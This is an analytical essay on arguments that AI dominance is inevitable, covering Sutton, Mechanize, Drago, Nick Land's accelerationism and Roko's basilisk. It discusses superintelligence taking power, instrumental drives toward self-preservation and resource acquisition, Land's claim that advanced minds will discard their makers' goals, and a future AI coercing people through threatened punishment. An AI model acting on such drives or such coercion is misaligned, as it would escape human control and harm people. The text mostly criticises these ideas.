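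There is no good reason to expect AI progress to stop at the human level. Patel gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that could beat any human player of the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which would beat AlphaGo every time. A company that reached the human level could decide to stop there, but progress would continue unless its rivals stopped too. This premise is therefore safe only if nobody can make the rivals stop.

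The claim that power goes to the most intelligent is harder to judge, because it seems much more accurate about species than about individual people. The future of chimpanzees now depends mostly on what people do. But the physicists who designed nuclear weapons did not command them, and the cleverest person in a country hardly ever runs it. Power also depends on money, law, loyalty and force. Sutton himself remarked that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs.

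A defender can reply that the differences in intelligence between people are tiny, and that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. That may be true, but a superintelligence able to take power would not necessarily take it. If it were successfully aligned, it might keep doing what its much less intelligent owners asked. Control could also pass to machines that never sought it, because owners who let AI run their businesses without checking every decision would probably outcompete owners who insisted on checking. This possibility makes the premise plausible but not certain.

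An argument that depends on several premises can be doubtful even when each premise is very likely. If each of Sutton's four premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These numbers are invented, but a one-in-three chance that at least one premise is false would be too high to call the conclusion inevitable. The conclusion is also broader than the claim that AI will dominate, because it includes a world in which people with computers in their brains stay in charge of all the machines.

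Patel accepted all four premises and still wanted to steer what happens. He said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian in the 1900s would have been wise to ask which kind was coming. He compared AI to children, whose parents try to give them decent values without planning their careers in detail. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. A change that nobody can prevent does not seem voluntary for the people who do not want it.

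### Is the course of technology fixed?

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, made an economic version of the argument in its 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company with the opposite aim, quotes it at length and attacks it in *Technocalvinism* (2025). The essay's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Once the prerequisites for an invention exist, someone soon makes it, and often several people do so independently.
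2. So physics and economic incentives settle which technologies humanity develops, and in roughly what order.
3. AI that replaces workers will eventually be far more competitive than AI that assists them.
4. Any country that refuses to adopt AI will fall far behind the rest.
5. So the automation of virtually all jobs will come whatever anyone decides.

Simultaneous invention is well documented. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone on the same day. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton mapped parallel discovery across 1,546 inventions. Mechanize adds that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies. It also estimates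 that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

This evidence best supports the claim that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have sold us the telephone. But governments might still have been able to stop both of them. A catalogue of inventions also omits everything people could have invented but didn't, so we can't use it to determine how often the prerequisites were in place and nothing happened.

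Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had excellent roads. He also notes that the Greeks built a geared computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Some historians think the wheel was of little use without animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow. These examples show that a technology can arrive centuries late, but they are weaker evidence that it can be avoided, because the Spanish eventually brought wheels to Mesoamerica. Drago objects that determinism is unfalsifiable if its defenders can always ask for more time. He is right, and a theory that allows for a delay of centuries is also not much use to someone deciding what to do this decade.

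His more practical example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years while it was too expensive to compete, and their support helped make it cheap. He thinks people could do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He also points out that OpenAI started as a nonprofit, funded by donors who did not expect a return. If donors could choose to speed up AI development, incentives alone did not determine when AI arrived.

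Fisher and Severini place the argument in a longer history. They separate people who think AI is certain to transform society from people who think it is merely likely to. In their account, the first group would have to know that non-biological intelligence is possible and that we could recognise it, that patterns from the distant past are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially instead of levelling off. They doubt that science can prove any of the three. Past extrapolations also give little reason for confidence. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Sceptics have made poor forecasts too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, fitted a levelling curve to internet use in the United States and expected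 it to settle at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

They may understate how much we can learn from evidence. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving, for instance, is much better evidence about the next few years than coal was about the twentieth century. But it can only support the claim that AI will probably dominate, not that it inevitably will.

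Fisher and Severini also argue that the belief can make itself true. Companies and governments that think AGI is bound to arrive will do almost anything to get it first, which makes it more likely to arrive. Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Each depositor may be right that the bank will fail, even though it fails only because they all expect it to.

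### Two technologies that people held back

Mechanize itself discusses nuclear power, which many governments have regulated heavily. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 although they worked. Mechanize argues that restraint was cheap because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job for nearly the same price. The history of submarines supports this. Nuclear submarines can stay down for months, while diesel ones have to come up for air, and the US Navy has kept running reactors through all the arguments about nuclear power on land.

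Governments banned one military technology, blinding laser weapons, before any army depended on it. By the mid-1990s both the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. In 1995 governments agreed on a protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies have not adopted them as standard weapons. Armies gave up very little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they already had many other ways to disable an enemy.

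These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. But they offer only modest hope to anyone who wants to hold back superintelligence, because in both cases people had good substitutes. Mechanize says the better comparison is with nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which several countries built despite efforts to stop them. Yet only nine countries have them, decades after the basic physics became public. A superintelligence might offer a larger advantage than any bomb. How much people would lose by giving it up depends on how much they could get from weaker AI, which is why Drago puts so much effort into arguing that tools for assisting workers could compete.

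### From "it will happen" to "we should hasten it"

According to Mechanize, people can only choose whether to speed up the AI revolution or leave someone else to begin it. Even if this is true, it does not follow that anyone should speed it up.

Death is a hard case for anyone who thinks that an outcome being inevitable is a reason to hasten it. Everyone now alive will presumably die, but it would be very strange for a doctor to conclude that she should hasten her patients' deaths. People spend large sums to delay death by a few months, even though they know they cannot avoid it. If AI is going to replace us, another thirty years before it does might be worth having for the same reason.

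Some dying patients want to die sooner, and they can have good reasons, usually pain or the loss of everything they enjoyed. The fact that they will die soon anyway only reduces what they give up, from decades of life to weeks. Similarly, the inevitability of AI could reduce what we lose by hastening it, without providing any benefit.

The claim is also unclear about what is inevitable. Advice to hasten AI's dominance is useless if the date is fixed, and if the date can move, people who slow development are achieving something too. Drago similarly complains that Marx called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. That is a little unfair to Marx, who could consistently believe that the revolution was certain and that a pamphlet would bring it sooner. But he would still have needed a reason to want it sooner.

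Several further premises could supply a reason in the case of AI:

- **Early benefits.** People alive now would gain from AI in ways that a later arrival could not make up for, for example because it cures them before they die.
- **Better builders.** Whoever gets there first will shape the outcome, and the people being urged to hurry would shape it better than their rivals.
- **Danger in delay.** A slow approach is riskier than a fast one, perhaps because it gives de Garis's two camps time to arm.
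- **A good successor.** AI dominance is valuable in itself. De Garis raised the possibility that humanity has a "moral duty" to begin the next phase of evolution.
- **Reward and punishment.** The AI that eventually dominates will treat people according to whether they helped it.
- **No extra harm.** Someone else would build it anyway, so the builder makes nothing worse and may as well take the profit.

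The last of these could at most excuse a builder, because it gives nobody a duty to help. It fails even as an excuse if the builder brings the date forward, which is the purpose of acceleration. Each of the others could support urgency, but each needs its own evidence, and someone can reject them all and still believe that AI will dominate. Butler and Vinge both expected machines to surpass us, and neither used that as a reason to hurry.

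Mechanize argues that full automation is inevitable and that it would be good for people. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, who is more of a technological determinist than most, complains that Mechanize's essay supports the second claim with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence. Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett had guessed earlier in 2025 that human wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that investments, welfare payments and charity would keep people well off without wages. If that is wrong, the inevitability of automation would be a reason to spend the remaining time finding another way for people to live.

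## Nick Land and capitalism as a self-building intelligence

Mechanize expects competition to make companies build AI that replaces workers. The English philosopher Nick Land goes further and thinks capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence at an early stage of building itself. Land taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In 1994 he gave a talk, "Meltdown", collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he began with a "technocapital singularity" capturing the Earth. His best-known line from that year, quoted in d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

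Land's 1990s essays mix philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, and it is often hard to tell what he is claiming. But they do contain an argument, and he has since stated parts of it more plainly.

### French philosophy and feedback loops

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari coined the word "deterritorialization". Land uses it to mean, roughly, the loosening of settled social bonds, which he thinks markets do better than anything else. In a village where custom decides who bakes the bread and whose son gets the bakery, a new supermarket can end both arrangements within a year without anyone arguing against them.

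In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it. They leaned towards going further, and took from Nietzsche the advice to "accelerate the process". Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), finds the same idea in an 1848 speech by Marx, who said he would vote for free trade because it would sharpen the conflict between workers and owners and so hasten the revolution. Land kept the idea of accelerating capitalism but dropped revolution as the goal.

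He also played down half of Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism, their claim that it is always setting up new fixed arrangements to replace the ones it dissolves. For example, the supermarket that broke up the village's customs may soon sign a long lease, start a loyalty scheme and hire a lobbyist.

Land's other main source was cybernetics, the study of systems that respond to their own effects. Negative feedback corrects a deviation and positive feedback enlarges it. If a room is 4 degrees too warm, a working thermostat might reduce the error to 2 degrees and then 1, while a faulty one might increase it to 6 and then 9. Land thinks equilibrium models of society all describe something like the working thermostat, but that capitalism is much more like the faulty one, because commerce and industry keep stimulating each other.

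In 1995 Land and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick. Its members, who included the cultural critic Mark Fisher, wrote "theory-fiction", which put French philosophers on the same level as *Neuromancer* and *The Terminator*, and they took as much from jungle music as from seminars. They expected digital technology to break up hierarchies very soon. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* recalls that Land told *The Guardian* in 1995 that a really big upheaval was coming in 1996. The group later hoped the millennium bug would bring one. Instead, the dotcom crash came and then, worse from Land's point of view, Facebook, where people used their own names.

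Land did better on the technology itself. In "Meltdown" he favoured neural networks, which learn from examples, over AI that programmers design from the top down. Today's language models are neural networks. He told Compact that people train these models instead of programming them, and that no one knows what is going on inside.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

Put together from "Meltdown", the 2017 introduction and *Teleoplexy* (2014), an essay that the small press Urbanomic published, Land's central argument is roughly this:

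1. Under capitalism, people keep diverting resources from consumption into better means of production.
2. Better means of production give them more to invest, so commerce and industry speed each other up.
3. Markets reward efficiency and intelligence, so the loop selects for intelligence.
4. As the loop tightens, more of it runs automatically and less of it depends on human decisions.
5. So capitalism and AI are one process, and people are the material it uses until it can do without them.
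6. So people should go further into the process instead of trying to restrain it.

Land's argument is descriptive up to and including the claim that people are temporary material, and someone who hated the prospect could accept that much. Only the last step is an endorsement, and it does not follow from the others. Land himself writes that the process has no purpose except its own growth, and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". Most people would take that as a reason to try to stop the process.

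The premise about investment is the safest. *Teleoplexy* takes it from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described production as becoming more "roundabout". A fishing family that eats less for a month so that one member can build a boat is producing fish in a roundabout way. Land has in mind something closer to a chip company that spends its profits on computers for designing better chips.

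But a positive feedback loop doesn't always lead to runaway growth. A savings account that pays 2% interest is a positive feedback loop, and it grows slowly. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Land doesn't estimate this, but Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it for AI research.

The claim about selection comes from Land's definition of "teleoplexy", which Diffractions Collective quotes. He describes an "absolute but obscure improvement" in qualities such as efficiency, intelligence and complexity, which markets track through productivity, competitiveness and the value of capital assets. But markets reward profit, and intelligence is only one way to make it. Cigarette companies, for example, made large profits for a century without increasing anyone's intelligence. A reader commenting on a review of Land's blog posts pointed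 out that successful capitalists also tend to lobby for barriers against new competitors. Land could answer that firms like these eventually lose to more intelligent ones, and he may be right over a long enough period.

The step from automation to independence is weaker. Capitalism can be outside any one person's control and still depend on millions of people who turn up for work, buy things and enforce contracts, just as a traffic jam that no driver controls still depends on drivers. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on Land's concept of capital, finds that he follows real and important tendencies in capitalism, but doubts that capital breaks away from human beings as he thinks. It also contrasts his singularity with the climate crisis. Capitalism needs harbours, farmland and a working electricity grid, and it could ruin them before anyone has built machines that can manage without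 people.

Land sometimes makes a far stranger claim. In a 1993 essay, "Machinic Desire", he wrote that what looks like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this means that a machine that does not yet exist is causing events now, and he gives no good evidence for it. On a milder reading, capitalism might look as if it were aiming at superintelligence for the same sort of reason that an eye looks designed for seeing, even though natural selection had no plan. But then the future causes nothing in the present, and the argument is only as strong as the claim that markets select for intelligence.

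### Noys, Srnicek and Williams

Benjamin Noys, who popularised the word "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), meant it as a criticism of Deleuze and Guattari and some of their French contemporaries. He thought they had arrived at a version of "the worse, the better", in which the way to get beyond capitalism is to have more of it. In his view, they relied on Marx's celebration of capitalism's powers and neglected his later work, which stressed how hard capitalism is to escape.

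Noys returned to the subject in *Malign Velocities* (2014). *A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham, 2015) reviewed the book together with an anthology of accelerationist writing and noted that both traced the tendency back over a much longer history. One of Noys's main complaints, quoted in Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State*, is that accelerationists want to return to labour as an "impossible and masochistic experience". The worst example came from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who wrote in 1974 that English workers enjoyed the destruction of their own bodies in the mines and foundries. Speeding up work can injure workers now, whatever capitalism eventually turns into.

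Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to reclaim accelerationism for the left in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that capitalism moves fast but only within the limits of what is profitable. Ten companies can race to deliver the same hamburgers, for example, without producing anything new. One of their models was Chile in the early 1970s, where Salvador Allende's socialist government tried to coordinate state-owned factories through a telex network and a central computer.

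Land replied that their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was "wholly artificial". He argued that anything able to keep acceleration going must by its nature be capital, so an unambiguously left-wing version could never gain serious momentum. This settles the dispute by definition. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit without private investors. If its rockets count as capital, socialists can have capital too. If they do not count because the Soviet economy later stagnated, Land is making a historical claim about which systems last, and he needs evidence for it. He has some, but it does not rule out a government building a superintelligence in a state laboratory, which would show that capitalism and AI are separable.

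### Hyperstition

Land's word "hyperstition" blends "hyper" and "superstition". Compact gives his definition as "fictions that make themselves real". Fisher and Severini argued that the belief that AGI is bound to arrive may be a hyperstition.

Language models provide a more direct example. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) studies two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about consciousness, religion, the end of the world and hyperstition itself. It traces the model's imagery to sacred texts, science fiction, obscure academic movements and posts from small online communities. For decades, people had written about machines that become conscious, and a model trained on an enormous quantity of human writing could then play the part of one. Such conversations can also end up in the training data for later models.

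The fiction has had a real effect here, but a smaller one than a believer in hyperstition might hope. Shanahan steered the model towards these subjects, so the conversations show only that it could play the part, and not that it would have done so without his steering. A machine that talks like a conscious character also need not be conscious. Writers, readers and a training run are enough to explain the example, with each cause coming before its effect, so it doesn't require signals from the future, which is how Land thinks of hyperstitions. Stories about helpful machines should work by the same mechanism, so it doesn't favour Land's future over any other.

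### Does intelligence have to value itself?

If the loop exists only to grow, there still has to be some reason for a person to want it to. Land's answer is that intelligence is worth wanting for its own sake, and that any sufficiently intelligent machine will agree. This puts him against the orthogonality thesis, on which a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. He argued the point on his blog, *Xenosystems*. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *Book review*, examines the posts at length. She used to work at MIRI, and she takes Land more seriously than most people from that background do. The case goes roughly as follows:

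1. A mind can become far more intelligent than people only by working on itself.
2. To do that, it has to want more intelligence.
3. A mind that works on itself will examine its goals too, and will not stay loyal to an arbitrary one that its makers gave it.
4. A mind that did stay loyal would lose to a rival that put everything into becoming more intelligent.
5. So the minds that prevail will value intelligence above everything else.

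The standard reply is that valuing something as a means does not make it a final goal. A superintelligence that cared only about postage stamps would want more intelligence because it would help it get more stamps. If an upgrade used up a million stamps, it would accept the upgrade if it then gained two million, but not if it gained half a million. A mind that valued intelligence for its own sake might upgrade in both cases. The two minds therefore behave alike as long as upgrades bring in more stamps than they use up, and the argument covers only that period.

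Land's answer drew on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would seek to preserve themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. Land claimed that these drives are the only real purposes there are, and that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means. That may well be true of people. Our ancestors needed food and allies to survive and reproduce, and we now enjoy meals with friends for their own sake. But something valued for its own sake is a final goal even if it began as a means. If final goals arise this way, the process could produce a mind that values collecting stamps as easily as one that values philosophy.

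Land also pointed out that evolution failed to make humans value spreading their genes above everything else, and concluded that a superintelligence would not stay fixed on making paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue that alignment is hard. It does suggest that a powerful mind may not keep the goal its maker intended. But the other goals humans have pursued include football, religion and gardening, and very few people have devoted themselves to becoming as intelligent as possible.

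Competition is a better argument, but it concerns which minds will survive, and the orthogonality thesis is only about which are possible. A stamp collector could put off collecting until it had beaten its rivals, so its strange goal would put it at almost no disadvantage while competing. Taylor similarly thinks a friendly AI and one that wants paperclips would both convert most of the Earth into computers and send probes across the galaxy, and would differ over what to do with it all perhaps millions of years later. But if "friendly" means leaving people their planet in the meantime, a friendly AI has to give up resources that a ruthless one would take. Competition could therefore select against kindness but not against a goal like collecting stamps, which would be bad for humanity whether or not Land is right about final goals.

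Land reworks a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he does not want to kill now. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land says Gandhi must either trust something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing or swallow the pill. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think", and argues that anyone who thinks about whether to obey it has already decided in its favour.

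A commenter under the *Book review* pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that put his values at less risk, or first work out what preserving them would mean. Taylor replied that thinking hard about such questions tends to change people's values anyway, which is plausible. But trusting one's own reasoning doesn't require trusting whatever a drug might put in its place. A doctor who refuses a drug because she reasons that it will leave her brilliant and cruel is using her intelligence. The claim that nobody can question the will-to-think without obeying it would also protect the will-to-think from every objection. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains about positions that make themselves immune to reasons in this way.

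Taylor disagrees with both Bostrom and Land. She rejects Bostrom's view that intelligence and goals are independent, because consistent preferences take intelligence. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Avoiding every trap of this kind takes a great deal of computation, so more intelligent minds tend to have more consistent goals. Simple minds also cannot represent some goals. Her example is a rabbit, which could not have a preference about how the stars are arranged. But she thinks even a perfectly consistent mind could have many different goals, so intelligence would not force it to adopt Land's.

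Her objection narrows the orthogonality thesis without making a superintelligence any safer. Even if Land were completely right, that would not be reassuring, because he promises only more intelligence, whereas the young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be moral. When people objected that this would doom humanity, Land answered that their objection did not show his claim was false. He was right about that, but the danger to humanity is still a good reason not to build a superintelligence.

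### Neoreaction

Land had a breakdown in the early 2000s after heavy amphetamine use, and later moved to Shanghai. In the 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction (or the Dark Enlightenment), an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. Its founding blogger, Curtis Yarvin, wanted a chief executive to run the state like a company. Land described neoreaction as Social Darwinist and wrote about race and eugenics, though he also criticised white nationalists. In 2017 an online school where he taught ended its relationship with him over tweets about Muslims and immigrants.

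These politics follow from his account of capital only if one adds that democracy slows capitalism's development and that slowing it is bad. In the 1990s he wanted to free capitalism from the "human security system". By the 2010s he blamed progressive universities, media and officials, which he and Yarvin called "the Cathedral", for preventing a "techno-commercial Singularity". Compact presents his work as one continuous project, while the media theorist McKenzie Wark, in Verso's *On Nick Land*, refuses to read his later positions into the early work. The founders of e/acc borrowed from his account of capital.

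The Cathedral also poses a problem for Land's theory. If professors and journalists can hold back the singularity, then capital is less independent of people than he claimed, and other people could presumably hold back the singularity on purpose. He had advised his allies to leave politics alone and look for ways out of existing states. But a similar mixture of religious conservatives, ethnic nationalists and technology investors came close to power through an election, when Donald Trump returned to office. Land told Compact that this had shocked him and that he could not pretend to have foreseen it.

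## Roko's basilisk and threats from a future AI

Nick Land wrote of an artificial intelligence that reaches back from the future to assemble itself, but he did not explain well how it could. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described how a future AI might help bring about its own creation without time travel. If people today can predict that the AI will punish them, they may start serving its goals before it exists. Readers came to call the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just learning of the threat supposedly put a person in danger.

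### What Roko wrote

Roko Mijic worried that giving money away could harm the donor's personal life. In "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", posted on 22 July, he argued that a very generous donor harms a few people a lot and helps billions a little. The donor's friends and partner notice the harm and retaliate, but the billions do not notice the help. The next day, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", he described a danger for donors who gave too little.

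The danger came from a well-meaning AI. Yudkowsky had proposed building a superintelligence to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, which means roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk* reproduces the central paragraph of Roko's post. Together with his comments underneath, it gives this argument:

1. An AI of this kind would want people to have done more, before it existed, to prevent existential catastrophes.
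2. People who expect punishment for giving too little will give more.
3. So the AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them.
4. That would be a terrible thing for it to do.
5. So nobody should build an AI that reasons like this.

Roko thought the future might be full of fun for people who ignored the problem and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who worked on it. Giving more out of fear would not reliably protect them, because the AI would have even more reason to threaten people who responded to threats. He admitted that this was unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

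Roko suggested that donors who were already worried buy a lottery ticket. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a buyer could expect to win in at least one of these branches. Roko thought that a firm commitment to donate the winnings might count as payment. But winning branches are as rare as winning tickets, and lotteries pay out less than they take in, so an AI that accepted this deal would raise less money on average than if donors had given it the price of the ticket.

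One commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute instead of more donations. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger (2015) quotes the exchange to show that Roko was arguing against Yudkowsky's plan. Roko wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out threats against people trying to reduce existential risk.

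The doubtful step in the argument is that an AI with good intentions would resort to torture. Yudkowsky later said the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it was about zero, and that if he expected a design to do this, he would build a different one. Most people approve of some deterrent punishment, such as fines for dangerous driving, so humanity's considered wishes might include a little of it, but it is hard to believe they would include torturing someone for giving away only half her income.

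### The popular version

In the best-known version, the AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it, so anyone who hears about it had better start helping. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes Roko's question roughly as a choice between helping an all-powerful AI into existence, which makes us obsolete, and refusing, which may bring eternal punishment. A programmer in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* gives the threat of punishment as the reason for deciding to work on an AI.

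In Roko's original version, the future AI punishes people for giving too little to reduce existential risk. A donor could avoid punishment by paying for safety research, even if that research delayed AI by ten years. In the popular version, the AI punishes people for failing to help build it, so only this version gives anyone a reason to hasten AI.

Bensinger thinks the change came from confusing a conditional claim with advice. Someone who warns that a dog will bite anyone who doesn't feed it may want you to feed the dog, or may want you not to get one. He blames the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki hostile to LessWrong, which described the basilisk as an argument people use to raise money but gave no example of anyone doing so. Other sites then repeated the charge. The misreading was understandable. Roko had mentioned giving more to avoid punishment, though he added that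 this might backfire, and hardly anyone could check his post because Yudkowsky had deleted it. Some later coverage has been more accurate. IFLScience's 2025 article *Roko's Basilisk* quotes the original sentence about donors and explains that the AI is trying to protect humanity.

### Newcomb's problem and bargains without contact

An ordinary threat works because the victim hears it before deciding what to do. An AI that does not exist yet cannot make one, and by the time it exists, the victim has already decided. The idea that its threat might still work comes from a dispute over a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

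*Cheating Omega*, another LessWrong post, gives the standard version of Newcomb's problem. A superintelligence called Omega offers you two boxes and lets you take either box A alone or both. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only box A, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has played many times and has never been wrong.

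Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among philosophers who work on the subject, ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because Omega has already filled them and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever is in box A. But people who reason this way leave with $1,000, while people who take only box A leave with a million. Even if Omega is right only 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and one-boxers average more as long as Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

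Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory. Its followers choose as if their decision also fixes the result wherever the same reasoning occurs, including in an accurate prediction of them. They take one box, because reasoning that led them to take two would also have led Omega to leave box A empty. The theory was still a sketch in 2010, and RationalWiki points out that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it postponed the formal presentation. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, developed a related theory, updateless decision theory, whose followers pick the best overall policy and stick to it.

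The same reasoning can produce cooperation. Suppose two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are exact copies, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each. A follower of timeless decision theory therefore cooperates with her copy, while a follower of causal decision theory defects.

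Acausal trade is a supposed bargain between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. Caspar Oesterheld, for example, argues that if we care about what happens in distant civilisations, we should give weight to the values of similar reasoners there, because this makes it more likely that they are doing the same for us, although neither side can ever check whether the other does.

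Roko saw that a similar arrangement might allow blackmail. In LessWrong's illustration, Alice lives before Bob exists but has read the program that will become Bob. The program rewards Alice if she left Bob a large sum of money and punishes her if she did not. If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice would see from the program that he would not punish her, since punishment could not change whether she had left the money. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might punish her, because her prediction and his decision would result from the same reasoning.

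Simulated copies matter for two reasons. The AI needs to know how a person would have responded to the threat, and it might find out by running a detailed model of that person's mind. It may also need to reconstruct a donor in order to punish her, since an AI built in 2090 could not reach someone who died in 2040. Punishing a copy deters the original only if she cares about the copy as she cares about herself, a view of identity that RationalWiki traces to the Extropians' mailing list. The AI would also need a great deal of information about her that would probably have been lost.

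RationalWiki concludes that the basilisk is meaningless to anyone who rejects this view of copies. That goes too far, because an AI could punish people who were still alive when it arrived.

### What the popular version assumes

With the decision theory added, the argument for helping goes like this:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence able to punish people for what they did before it existed.
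2. It will want people to have brought it about sooner.
3. Some people can now predict that it would punish anyone who knew about it and did not help.
4. Their prediction depends closely enough on what it will really do to give it a reason to carry out the punishment.
5. It will be able to tell who knew and who helped, and to punish either those people or copies they care about.
6. The risk of this punishment outweighs both the cost of helping and any risk that comes from helping.
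7. So anyone who knows about it should help to build it.

A benevolent AI might well want to exist sooner because, as RationalWiki explains, people it could have saved die every day. Yudkowsky had also used this argument in his case for speed. The AI would have a harder time working out who helped create it. The science fiction writer Charles Stross objected that if the AI develops by repeatedly redesigning itself, present-day people will have contributed only remotely to its creation, so punishing them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother. His objection is a good one for most people, but not for the engineers who write the first version or the investors who pay them.

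It is also unclear what counts as help. A programmer who goes to work for one AI company makes it slightly less likely that its competitors will build a superintelligence first. If a competitor's system turns out to be the one that punishes people, her work will have hindered its creation.

RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions that must all hold for the basilisk to be a threat, and points out that such a long chain is improbable. But a believer can accept this and still be afraid, because even a small chance of a sufficiently horrible punishment may seem worth avoiding.

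### A rival AI and Pascal's Wager

Suppose that helping would reduce a person's welfare by 100 units, and that the punishment would reduce it by 1,000,000,000. If the chance of punishment for not helping is one in a million, the expected loss from punishment is 1,000 units. It seems worth losing 100 units to avoid that.

Now suppose there is also a 0.95 in a million chance that a rival AI emerges instead and inflicts the same punishment on people who did help. Helping still avoids an expected punishment of 1,000 but adds one of 950, so the gain from helping falls to 50. Since helping costs 100, she should keep her money.

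If *p* is the chance of punishment for not helping, *q* the chance of punishment for helping, *L* the loss from being punished and *C* the loss from helping, then helping is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. With these numbers, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than one in ten million. A rival half as likely as the basilisk would not change the answer, so imagining a rival is not enough for the objection to succeed. But nobody can estimate the motives of machines that do not exist that precisely. Making the punishment a thousand times as bad doesn't help, because a difference of one in ten billion would then decide the matter.

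A defender's best reply is that the two AIs are not equally plausible. Almost any AI with a goal has some reason to want people to have built it, and it is hard to see why it would punish its own creators. An AI that punishes people simply for helping is therefore unlikely. However, one company's AI might punish people who had worked for another company, and a benevolent AI might punish people for gambling with everyone's lives by rushing. This second kind of punishment seems more plausible than the popular basilisk's, since the AI in Roko's post was supposed to care about existential risk.

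The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal made a similar argument about God. In Pascal's Wager, living as a believer requires a finite sacrifice, and the reward if God exists is infinite, so a person should believe however unlikely God's existence seems. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who damns people for believing out of calculation. Because the stakes are infinite, the expected value of believing then becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The basilisk's stakes are finite, so the expected value is defined, but it depends on a difference between probabilities that nobody knows. According to RationalWiki, Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's Wager in 2020 and thought the same objection defeated both.

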